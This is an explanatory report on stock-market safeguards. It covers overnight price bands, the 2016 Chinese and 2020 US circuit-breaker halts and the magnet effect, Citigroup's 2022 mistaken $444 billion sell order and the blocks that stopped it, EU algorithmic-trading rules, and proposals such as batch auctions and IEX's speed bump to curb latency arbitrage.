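For cheap stocks, the bands are much wider than 20%. If a stock closed at $1 or more, each limit must be at least $3 from its reference price. A $5 stock can therefore trade between $2 and $8, or 60% either way. A stock at $3 or less has no effective lower limit. Cheap stocks also tend to belong to small companies, whose shares are likely to have the fewest buyers at night.

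Trading will not pause automatically when the price reaches a limit. If news at 10:00 p.m. makes the $50 stock worth $25, sellers can't offer it below $35.20 and buyers won't pay that much, so trading will stop. The primary exchange may then halt the stock, which keeps it closed for the rest of the overnight session. This avoids a reopening auction at 2:00 a.m. with very few participants, but investors who want to sell have to wait.

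The overnight bands end at 4:00 a.m. because many companies publish earnings and other news before the market opens, and the exchanges want prices to respond freely. The plan therefore has no bands between 4:00 and 9:30 a.m., when trading is still thin.

The exchanges expect the overnight bands to start on 6 December 2026, the day the processors plan to begin overnight service. 24X, a new exchange, asked the SEC for permission to trade overnight before the processors were ready. In their letter proposing the bands, the exchanges say that overnight trading can begin without them. If the bands were late, protection would depend on each venue's own limits, and venues that compete for overnight orders have a reason to keep those limits loose.

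The approved design is temporary. The exchanges plan to collect data on overnight trading and then propose a permanent version. MEMX, another exchange, raised the question of whether heavily traded stocks should have moving bands at night as well in a 2025 poll of its members, *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading*. It suggested that pauses might also be useful for those stocks, because a reopening auction could set a new reference price.

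## Market-wide trading halts in China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

In 2016, China's market-wide circuit breaker closed the share market early on two of the breaker's first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the mechanism. The US circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and the exchanges then recommended making it permanent.

### How the US thresholds changed

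US exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges have changed the breakers since. The group consists of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from trading firms, a bank and a fund manager.

The original thresholds were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, or about 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in January 1997, when 350 points was about 5.4%. By October, 350 points was 4.54%.

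On 27 October 1997 the Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., reaching the first threshold, and trading stopped for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the Dow had lost another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff found that the Dow had fallen as far as the first threshold on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little sign that the market had run out of buyers. Observers generally thought afterwards that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have encouraged selling after the first halt.

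In April 1998 the exchanges moved the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. The Flash Crash of 2010 did not reach even the 10% threshold, so the exchanges lowered the three levels to 7%, 13% and 20% and switched to the broader S&P 500 index. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, but each threshold can trigger a halt only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

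### Two early closes in China

China introduced its circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices in 2015. The breaker was tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A move of 5% up or down before 2:45 p.m. halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day, according to China Daily (2016). Falls of almost the same size had halted the US market in 1997, and US exchanges had since decided that such falls were too small to justify a halt.

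On 4 January, the first trading day, the index spent most of the morning about 4% down, according to a UBS analyst's report carried by the financial news site 鉅亨網 (2016). The loss reached 5% at 1:13 p.m., soon after the lunch break. After trading resumed, it reached 7% in less than six minutes, according to *A股熔断 三大信号牵动后市* (徐, 2016). Those minutes made up about 4% of the day's trading time but 11% of the day's trading in the index's stocks.

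The China Securities Regulatory Commission defended the rule the next morning. In a statement reprinted in 科技日报's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016), it argued that the halt had given investors some time to cool off and that the market needed time to adapt to a new rule.

On 7 January the index opened 1.66% down and was down 5% by about 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening. It was down 7% about two minutes after trading resumed, according to 唐 (2016). The market had been open for less than 15 minutes in total.

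The exchange also could not stop trading at exactly 5%, because calculating the index and halting both markets took time. By the time the first halt took full effect, the index was down 5.38%. When trading resumed, a further fall of only 1.62 percentage points would therefore close the market for the day.

That night the regulator suspended the rule. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but its "negative effect" outweighed the positive one, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). The regulator also acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which investors speed up a fall by selling as the index nears a threshold, according to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*.

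The spokesman was probably right that the circuit breaker did not start the fall. *A股再度熔断 “心结”待解价值渐显* (李, 2016) listed several other causes on 7 January, including a weaker currency, a lower oil price and losses on foreign share markets. Investors also expected large shareholders to sell once a temporary ban on their sales expired.

The Shanghai Composite Index rose 1.97% on 8 January, the first day without the circuit breaker, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* (2016). This is weak evidence that the rule had been holding prices down, because the regulator had also announced limits on those shareholders' sales the day before.

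### Four halts in March 2020

The US halts came as COVID-19 spread and parts of the economy shut down. This table compares the two countries, with falls measured from the previous day's close:

| Date | Start of first halt, local time | First threshold | Largest fall | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2016, China | 1:13 p.m. | 5% | About 7% | About 7% |
| 7 January 2016, China | 9:42 a.m. | 5% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
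| 9 March 2020, US | 9:34 a.m. | 7% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March 2020, US | 9:35 a.m. | 7% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March 2020, US | 9:30 a.m. | 7% | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March 2020, US | 12:56 p.m. | 7% | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The first three halts started within six minutes of the opening, and the one on 16 March started after one second. On all three days, bad news had arrived overnight and E-mini futures had already fallen to their 5% overnight limit. The fall on 18 March began at around 10:45 a.m. and took more than two hours to reach 7%.

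Prices both rose and fell after the halts. On 9 March the S&P 500 recovered from a 7% loss to a 5.5% loss, then fell again. On 16 March it reopened lower, recovered during the day, and dropped again in the last 35 minutes after President Trump said that the virus might not be under control until July or August. On 18 March it fell further after reopening but then regained almost half of its losses. The index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days.

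The mechanics of the halts mostly worked as planned. Trading stopped in more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. Coordination between the stock and futures markets was the weakest part. CME learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps.

### How a halt can speed up a fall

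The magnet effect starts when a trader fears being unable to sell later. Suppose a fund must sell 10,000 shares today. If it sells 5,000 at a time, an hour apart, each sale lowers the price it receives by 5 cents a share, so the two sales cost it $500 in total. Selling all 10,000 at once lowers the price by 10 cents a share and costs $1,000, so the fund would normally split the sale.

Now suppose a halt might close the market before the second sale, and holding the 5,000 unsold shares overnight would cost the fund $5,000. If the chance of a halt is 5%, splitting the sale costs $738 on average, still cheaper than selling everything now. If the chance is 20%, splitting costs $1,450 on average, so the fund sells everything now.

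That larger sale pushes the price down by 10 cents instead of 5. The index moves closer to the threshold, the chance of a halt rises, and funds that were willing to wait at 20% may decide to sell too. Each fund is acting sensibly, but their combined sales bring on the halt they wanted to avoid.

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, modeled this argument formally. In his model, traders have a given amount to trade and choose when to trade. A possible halt makes them trade earlier, when fewer others are ready to take the opposite side, so prices move more. He also considered a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller, less liquid one. Some traders then move to the smaller market. Prices become steadier in the main market and more variable in the smaller one, so a regulator that looked only at the main market would overestimate the benefit.

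Subrahmanyam's model takes traders' need to trade as given. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, tried to explain that need. In their model, trading is continuous, no information is hidden, and two groups of investors disagree about a company's future dividends. If the price falls by a set percentage, the market closes for the rest of the day.

In normal trading, the optimists borrow money to buy extra shares. This is safe because they can sell some whenever the price drops. Once trading halts, they can't sell, and a large fall could leave them owing more than they own, so they have to sell shares to repay their debt before the halt. Only the pessimists can buy these shares, so the price must fall until the pessimists are willing to put all their wealth into shares.

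Suppose the optimists own 90% of the wealth and value a share at $100, while the pessimists own 10% and value it at $98. Without a circuit breaker, the price is a harmonic average of the two values, weighted by wealth:

1 ÷ (0.9/100 + 0.1/98) = $99.80

When trading halts, the price is $98, no matter how little wealth the pessimists have. The threat of a halt therefore lowers the price by $1.80, from $99.80. If the pessimists owned half the wealth, the normal price would be $98.99, and the threat would lower it by only 99 cents. Surprisingly, the model predicts that a circuit breaker disturbs prices more when pessimists hold less wealth.

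The optimists expect this and start selling before the price reaches the threshold. In the paper's main example, a normal day's volatility (the typical size of price moves) is 3% and the market closes after a fall of 5%. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold reaches 6%, almost twice its level without a circuit breaker. Three quarters of the way through, it reaches only 4.5%, because a halt would lock traders into their positions for less time.

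A circuit breaker also has a benefit in the model, because it makes very large daily price swings less likely. However, the model leaves out panic and missing information, the main reasons for having a halt. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a market collapse to a bank run, in which people sell because they expect others to sell first. A halt can interrupt such a run, but it also gives traders a new reason to start one if they expect it to lock them in.

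### Tests of the magnet effect

In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) tested the model with records of individual E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. They found that as the market approached the nearest threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises. Volatility rose faster as the threshold got closer, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

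The general rise in volatility is weak evidence, because markets usually become more volatile when they fall, with or without a circuit breaker. The acceleration near the threshold is more persuasive. But from 2013 until the working group's report in 2021, the S&P 500 fell 6% or more during only five days, all between 9 and 18 March 2020. The evidence closest to the thresholds therefore comes mostly from one crisis, when news about the virus could also have made prices more volatile.

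In 2016, an SEC advisory subcommittee recommended raising the first threshold from 7% back to 10%, partly because of evidence from China that selling intensified near a limit. The working group saw no such effect at the 7% and 13% thresholds in March 2020. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. On all four days with halts, the index settled at levels that seemed unrelated to either threshold.

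This is weak evidence against a magnet effect. The theory predicts that a halt becomes more likely as the market nears a threshold, so a fall that stops short of one doesn't contradict it. A fall that continues after a halt is little evidence of what traders did before it. The three halts near the opening are also poor tests, because traders had almost no time to react to the approaching threshold while the share market was open. The halt on 18 March is the best test of the four, but one day is not enough to settle the question.

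The group also concluded that the halts had calmed the market. On the early-halt days, the opening and reopening auctions together matched about as many shares as a normal opening auction in January, so buyers had not disappeared. The group's evidence on volatility is less clear. In its detailed analysis, it found that volatility settled at about the level of other turbulent days that spring, but in its conclusions it wrote that volatility returned to January's level.

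A second study, by the exchanges' global trade association, supports the group. According to DerivSource, it used detailed trading data from March 2020 and found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. Exchanges run the circuit breakers, so both studies come from organizations with an interest in showing that the breakers work. Any comparison of trading before and after a halt is also hard to interpret, because halts happen at the worst moments and trading might have become calmer anyway.

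Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold in March 2020, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

Evidence on limits for single stocks is mixed too. China has long limited how far each stock can move in a day. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that these limits had the opposite of a magnet effect, but it also describes a study of the Tehran stock exchange that found a magnet effect, to which institutional investors contributed more than others. Sellers can still trade at a price limit if a buyer returns, so they have less reason to rush than before a market-wide halt.

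### Why the same device worked differently

The details of the rules help explain the different results. China's second threshold was only two percentage points beyond its first, compared with six in the US. If an index falls by 0.3 percentage points a minute after a halt, a trader in China has less than seven minutes to sell before the next halt, and a trader in the US has 20. China's 15-minute halt was meant to calm traders, but it also gave them time to realize that they might have only a few minutes left to sell.

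The next halt was also much worse for traders in China, because it closed the market until the following day. If volatility is 3% over China's four-hour trading day, a typical price move in 15 minutes is about 0.75%, since typical moves grow with the square root of time. A trader unable to trade for a full day therefore faces about four times as much risk as one unable to trade for 15 minutes. In the US, only the 20% threshold closes the market for the day, and the S&P 500 has not come close to it under the current rules, so the working group drew no conclusion about a magnet effect at that threshold.

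China's first threshold was also low for such a volatile market. The S&P 500 had fallen 7% or more during the day only 16 times since 1962, including the four days in March 2020. The CSI 300 reached its 5% threshold twice in four days. Chen argued that China should have set wider limits than the US because its prices normally move more. A tight limit interrupts ordinary trading more often, and prices more often come close enough to it that the magnet effect can occur.

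Halts on two days in China and four in the US are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered. The two markets were also reacting to different news, and in the US, central bank and government support helped lift prices on some of the days between halts. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that traders adapt to a limit they know about, so how the limit is calibrated helps determine whether it calms a fall or hastens it.

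A circuit breaker's threshold is hard to calibrate from past data because traders sell early to avoid a halt. If the index fell 5% on ten days in ten years without a circuit breaker, a regulator might expect a 5% threshold to halt trading about once a year. But with the rule in place, early selling may push the index down 5% on some days when it would otherwise have stopped at 4%. Chen and colleagues warned that regulators who ignore this effect could choose a threshold that is much too tight.

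One possible solution is a different trigger. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, in a theoretical model, that the magnet effect is weaker when a halt is triggered by high volatility instead of a set price. Chen similarly suggested that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading. Such a trigger could let trading continue during an orderly response to bad news, but traders might find it harder to predict when trading will stop, and they could also learn to anticipate a volatility trigger. Neither the Chinese nor the US episode tested whether it would work better.

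## Citigroup's mistaken sell order of 2 May 2022: warnings and hard blocks

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders worth $444 billion. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and several European share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes. In 2024 two UK regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. They were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms.

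Knight Capital's program ran without anyone approving its orders, whereas at Citigroup a person saw the order on several screens and approved it each time. The order triggered both hard blocks, which the sender can't override, and soft warnings, which the sender can dismiss. The regulators published what each control stopped, so we can compare blocks and warnings more directly than usual.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

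Citigroup had received a request to sell futures on a global share index. The trade would leave the firm exposed to a fall in share prices, so the trader set out to hedge by selling shares, starting with $58 million of European ones. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable that morning, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system.

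The system had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed the intended dollar value, 58 million, into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket was more than 7,600 times too large. It contained orders in 349 stocks across 13 countries.

The trader did check the size, using a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's index price. That price was missing, so the system used −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the order's actual value.

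### What each control stopped

At 8:56 a.m. a window opened with 711 warnings. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which rejected any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. Most of the rest were soft warnings about orders above $50 million or above 30% of a stock's average daily volume. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" rather than "Cancel all". A second window then showed the 291 remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

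The orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system, which rejected seven of them because of missing data and market holidays. As it began selling the rest in small pieces, four automatic controls suspended 242 orders, apparently mostly because the program was sending too many messages.

| Control | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders | $248 billion | $196 billion |
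| Soft warnings | None | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation window | None | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart's entry checks | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Alerts to monitoring staff | None | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

The automatic controls stopped $418 billion, or 94%, of the mistaken basket, while the soft warnings and the confirmation window stopped none of it. However, nearly all of the suspended orders had already partly traded by the time they were suspended, and monitoring staff could release them again.

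This comparison is a little unfair to soft warnings. Regulators investigated this order because the warnings had failed, and would not have investigated a day when a trader heeded one and corrected the mistake. Citigroup could not have supplied good evidence about such days either. Its internal auditors had found in August 2020 that nobody in its European business monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

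The dollar amount blocked also overstates how well the hard blocks worked. They removed more than half of the basket's value, but what they let through was still about 3,400 times what the trader wanted to sell.

### The effect on European shares

CitiSmart was using a VWAP (volume-weighted average price) program, which spreads an order over the day according to how much of the stock usually trades at each time. This reduces a large order's effect on the market, but the program does not check whether the order is too large for the market. If a million shares of a stock trade on a normal day, 20,000 of them in one ten-minute period, the program would sell 2% of its order in that period. That is 1,000 shares of a 50,000-share order, which the market can easily absorb, but 200,000 shares of a 10-million-share order, or ten times the usual volume.

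Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of large European companies outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The regulators wrote only that the sales "coincided with" the drop, but Citigroup very likely caused much of it. The firm was selling an average of $100 million of shares a minute on a UK holiday, when fewer people are usually trading, and the drop lasted only a few minutes.

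The slow schedule gave the trader time to cancel the orders at 9:10, when less than 1% of the $189 billion that the program accepted had traded.

### Why the people involved did not catch it

The warning window showed only 18 of its 711 lines at a time, and the trader could override the warnings without scrolling down. Reading every line at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes. Nearly all the lines described effects of the same mistake, one stock at a time.

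One soft warning concerned the whole basket, which had exceeded a $100 million threshold. It was at the bottom of the list and did not give the basket's value, which Citigroup called "wave notional". It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

Traders also had reason to think warnings were unimportant. In November 2020, another trade on the same desk went wrong after a trader closed a pop-up about price limits. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader indicated that the desk often saw this pop-up because of problems with data and limit prices. The law firm Linklaters argues in *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* that the system's design may have trained traders to override warnings without reading them.

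A simple example shows how that habit can form. Suppose a trader sees ten warning windows a day, each takes a minute to read, and one in 5,000 reveals a serious mistake. The trader would catch one mistake for about every 83 hours of reading, or about one every two years. That time is well spent for a firm that could lose $48 million, but the trader gives up ten minutes every day and in most years finds no serious mistake.

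The FCA thought a better window would have helped, arguing that well-designed pop-ups let traders pause and reflect. But the confirmation window was short and showed the correct total of $196 billion, and the trader still clicked "OK". It may have failed because it came last, after the trader had seen a figure that seemed to confirm the size. A window that made the trader retype the total might work better. Still, a click does not prove that anyone thought about the order, a problem with human approval that Susquehanna had raised in 2000.

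The team that normally monitored the firm's own orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, six minutes before the mistake. One of the team's jobs had been vacant for a year. Within about six seconds, CitiSmart produced 284 alerts about orders above $25 million, but the person covering did not escalate them. The cause of the market's fall was on the covering desk's own monitoring screen, but the desk was searching newswires for it and answering clients' questions about the fall.

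A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

The trader noticed the mistake at 9:07 on a different screen, which displayed the firm's risk system. It should have shown a bet of about $1 billion on shares rising, but it showed a bet of $800 million on shares falling, and that figure was growing quickly. The figure alerted the trader when 711 warnings had not, probably because it was a single number that contradicted what the trader expected. Cancelling the orders then took several attempts over three and a half minutes, during which Citigroup would have sold another $350 million of shares at the average pace.

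### The missing limit on the whole basket

The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, so with a limit of $2 billion per order, a basket of 349 stocks could reach $698 billion without triggering the block on value. The solution is a limit on the total, as it is in the SEC's example of a faulty program that sends thousands of small orders.

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on whole baskets since May 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The firm had never installed this block in Europe. Citigroup also had a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but only for orders that did not go through CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA concluded that either control would have stopped the entire basket.

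The regulator is probably right that a hard block on the basket's value would have stopped the orders. The soft warning on the same quantity could not obtain that value, and a hard block with the same fault might have let the orders through. But the soft warning still triggered, and the confirmation window added up the remaining orders. A hard block should reject an order when the data needed to check it is missing.

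Within two weeks Citigroup added both blocks to the European system and cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million. These limits would still miss some large mistakes. If a trader typed 500,000 into the wrong box, the basket would be worth $3.8 billion, just under the new basket limit, and the average order for each stock would be only $11 million. Unless an order exceeded 95% of a stock's daily volume, the system would show only soft warnings.

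A much lower hard limit would catch that mistake but would also reject genuine trades. The client's request on 2 May alone left Citigroup with about $1 billion to hedge. One compromise is a hard block that a second person can lift after checking the order. If only ten baskets a year exceed $500 million, the second person has time to examine each one, which no one can do with hundreds of warnings in a window.

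How well a limit works depends on who can change it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the firm changed a maximum-value control about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. In 31 of those cases they raised the limit.

Even an approved change can outlast its purpose. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised CitiSmart's threshold for suspending an order from a 5% price move to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new threshold before 2 May 2022, when the control suspended only eight orders. The firm reviewed it after the incident and returned it to 5%. A limit that is too loose goes unnoticed until something goes wrong, because it doesn't annoy people by interrupting trading every day as an overly tight one does.

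### The fines

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Unlike Knight's fine, the two fines together exceeded the firm's trading loss.

The FCA based its fine on revenue since May 2013, when the New York desk got its basket limit. From then on, the firm had the remedy but did not use it in Europe. The regulator also blamed the design of the warning window, outdated thresholds and poor monitoring.

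The Prudential Regulation Authority put more weight on the firm's history. The regulator had repeatedly told Citigroup that its controls were too weak, and in August 2020 it wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. Citigroup had fixed many of the problems that its own auditors found, but not quickly or completely enough. It had also tested its controls one system at a time, and had never tested what would happen in the next system after a trader wrongly overrode a warning in the first.

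This was the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the regulator on the case.

### What MiFID II and RTS 6 require

Those rules come from MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities trading, which the UK largely kept after leaving the EU. Article 17 requires firms that use trading algorithms to have suitable limits and to prevent mistaken orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out the details.

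Before using a new algorithm, a firm must test it separately from its live systems and get approval from someone chosen by senior management. The firm must also set limits on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of venues it uses.

Every order must pass pre-trade controls. According to the law firm CMS in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, these include price limits, maximum order values and volumes, and caps on messages and on repeated automatic trades. The trading firm must also have a kill function and be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order.

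The firm must assess its own compliance once a year. Its risk managers write a report, its internal auditors (if it has any) check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This test measures capacity, so passing it doesn't show that the systems would reject a basket 7,600 times too large.

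RTS 6 therefore requires more than the US Market Access Rule on testing and kill switches, but both let firms set the size of most limits. Citigroup's order reached the market even though the firm had hard blocks, soft warnings, live monitoring and yearly reviews of its thresholds.

### What supervisors still find

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls and that self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. However, some firms had not recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. Some firms' simulations were too simple or covered too few market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms from outside relied on the seller's tests. A few self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6.

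The regulator asked two of the firms for attestations, or formal assurances, that they would make progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). It found adequate controls at all ten firms, which is reassuring but not strong evidence that the controls would work. The review relied mainly on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. Knight's controls had also passed a review that confirmed they existed. The sample also did not include large banks like Citigroup.

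After the May 2022 crash that hit Nordic markets, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, examined firms' pre-trade controls with national regulators and reached a less favorable conclusion. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

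The briefing treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft warnings as strongly recommended, according to CMS. *Mind the gaps*, by the consultancy Deloitte, adds that firms should support their thresholds with data and check running totals, so that splitting an order doesn't get it past a limit. Checking running totals addresses the gap in Citigroup's hard blocks. ESMA also advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm when they change its limits, and warns that many small changes can add up to a large untested one. None of this is binding, though, and it does not apply to UK firms.

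According to ESMA, the rules on algorithmic trading apply if a computer sets an order's price, timing or size, even when a trader has to approve the order before it goes out.

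## Attempts to slow the speed race: speed bumps, batch auctions and Regulation AT

Price bands, halts and kill switches limit the damage when automated trading goes wrong, but they don't reduce firms' incentive to be faster than their rivals. Some economists have proposed changing how exchanges match orders so that tiny differences in speed no longer matter, and the exchange IEX has built a delay with a similar aim. US futures regulators instead drafted Regulation AT, a set of duties for firms that trade by algorithm, and abandoned it in 2020.

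### Why being slightly faster pays

Latency arbitrage means trading against a stale quote before its owner can cancel it. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed it on the way modern exchanges process messages one at a time in order of arrival. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has the same equipment, the exchange still has to process one message first.

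Suppose a market maker is offering shares at $20.02 when news lifts their value to $20.10. It tries to cancel the offer while four equally fast rivals try to buy. Each of the five messages is equally likely to arrive first, so the market maker loses eight cents a share four times out of five, or 6.4 cents on average. If this happens once for every 20 ordinary trades of the same size, the market maker must earn about a third of a cent more per share on each of those trades to cover the loss. Investors, who take no part in the race, pay for it through a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

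The firms themselves may not gain much either. Suppose five equally fast firms split the $100 million a year that races in a market are worth, winning $20 million each. A faster data link costs $15 million a year, and a firm that had it alone would win all $100 million. If one firm buys it, the others must follow or win nothing. Once all five have it, each wins $20 million again but keeps only $5 million, until someone offers an even faster link. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, the same structure as the competition between broker-dealers over naked access.

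Trading firms have spent heavily on speed. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, cites a privately built $300 million cable completed in 2010. Firms have since added microwave links and put their trading programs directly onto hardware.

Budish and colleagues found that competition had only raised the speed a firm needed to capture arbitrage opportunities, without making them smaller or rarer. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on this research, describes the opportunities as looking like a "constant". The researchers estimated that one of them, arbitrage between S&P 500 futures and the ETF that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year.

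### What the London Stock Exchange's messages showed

For years nobody could measure the whole race, because public market data records only the winners. If five firms try to buy at the same stale quote, the data shows one trade and none of the four failed attempts.

An exchange's message records include failed attempts to take or cancel quotes. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used about 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, which the FCA had obtained using its legal powers. The messages covered the UK's 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel quotes in the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The attempts had to fall within a window that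 averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. Light travels about a mile in 5 microseconds. The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money if the researchers valued the trade one second later. But each of the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day, about one a minute.

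Six firms won 82% of the races. Of the quotes taken in races, they took 80% but had posted only 42%, so much of the money went from other firms to these six.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated what this costs investors by dividing the profits from races by the value of all other trading. The result was 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Traders paid a little over 3 basis points in total for immediate execution, so ending latency arbitrage would cut that cost by about 17%.

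This estimate depends heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

| | Within 50 microseconds | Main estimate | Within 3 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily races per stock, 100 largest companies | 297 | 537 | 800 |
| Share of trading volume in races | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Possible cut in the cost of trading | 7% | 17% | 42% |

A short window misses races between firms with different equipment, while a long one may include firms that were not really racing. Even the lowest of these estimates is hard to reconcile with a claim by a lobbyist for high-speed traders that widespread latency arbitrage is a "myth". But the researchers acknowledge that 53 pence on £10,000 is too little to matter much to an ordinary saver.

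Their best-known and least certain estimate is that races in shares were worth about $5 billion a year worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They put the figure at $7 billion for 2020, an unusually busy year. These totals assume that other markets resemble London's in 2015.

Newer research has not replaced the London figures. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), a study of trading on blockchains, still uses them as its benchmark for conventional markets. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines futures trades on the CME made within microseconds of each other. It treats races as the leading explanation for this close timing, but could not confirm it because the CME's public data leaves out failed attempts.

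### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, in which exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Exchanges already use similar auctions to open trading each day. Under this proposal, they would hold one after another all day.

Suppose the stale offer at $20.02 is for 1,000 shares. Firm A's order to buy them arrives 40 milliseconds into a batch, and firm B's arrives 5 microseconds later. On today's exchanges, A buys all the shares at $20.02. In a batch auction, A's earlier arrival doesn't matter, and the market maker has almost 60 milliseconds left to cancel its offer. If it doesn't cancel, A and B have to compete on price. If A is willing to pay $20.09 and B $20.10, B gets the shares at a price between those two, and the market maker receives nearly what the shares are worth.

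Being faster still helps if the batch closes between the two orders. With orders 5 microseconds apart and batches of 100,000 microseconds, this happens once in 20,000 races. At the rate measured in London, there are roughly 54,000 races a day in the 100 largest companies, and speed would decide about three of them.

To offset a speed advantage, a batch has to be long compared with the difference in speed between firms. *Libra* (2019) gives the chance that two orders fall into the same batch as (L − d)/L, where L is the length of the batch and d is the time between the orders. If one firm is a millisecond slower than another and batches last two milliseconds, the slower firm's order misses the faster firm's batch half the time.

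In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim also argued that batch auctions would make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be available at each price. That is plausible for a drop that lasts a fraction of a second, but batching would probably have done little on 6 May 2010, when the futures market was short of buyers for minutes.

Slower trading does not always protect the firms that offer quotes. According to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, research on blockchain markets found that processing trades more often reduces losses to arbitrage. On many of these markets, a formula sets the price and nobody cancels the quote when news arrives, so a longer wait gives the quote more time to become stale.

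Major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). Aquilina and colleagues point out that firms earning billions from the race have a strong incentive to keep the current system. Exchanges also have an interest in keeping it, because they sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own.

### IEX's 350-microsecond delay

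IEX sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of optical fiber, which delays it by 350 microseconds. This "speed bump" does not by itself change who wins a race, because two orders that enter the coil 5 microseconds apart leave it 5 microseconds apart, and a market maker's request to cancel a quote goes through the coil too.

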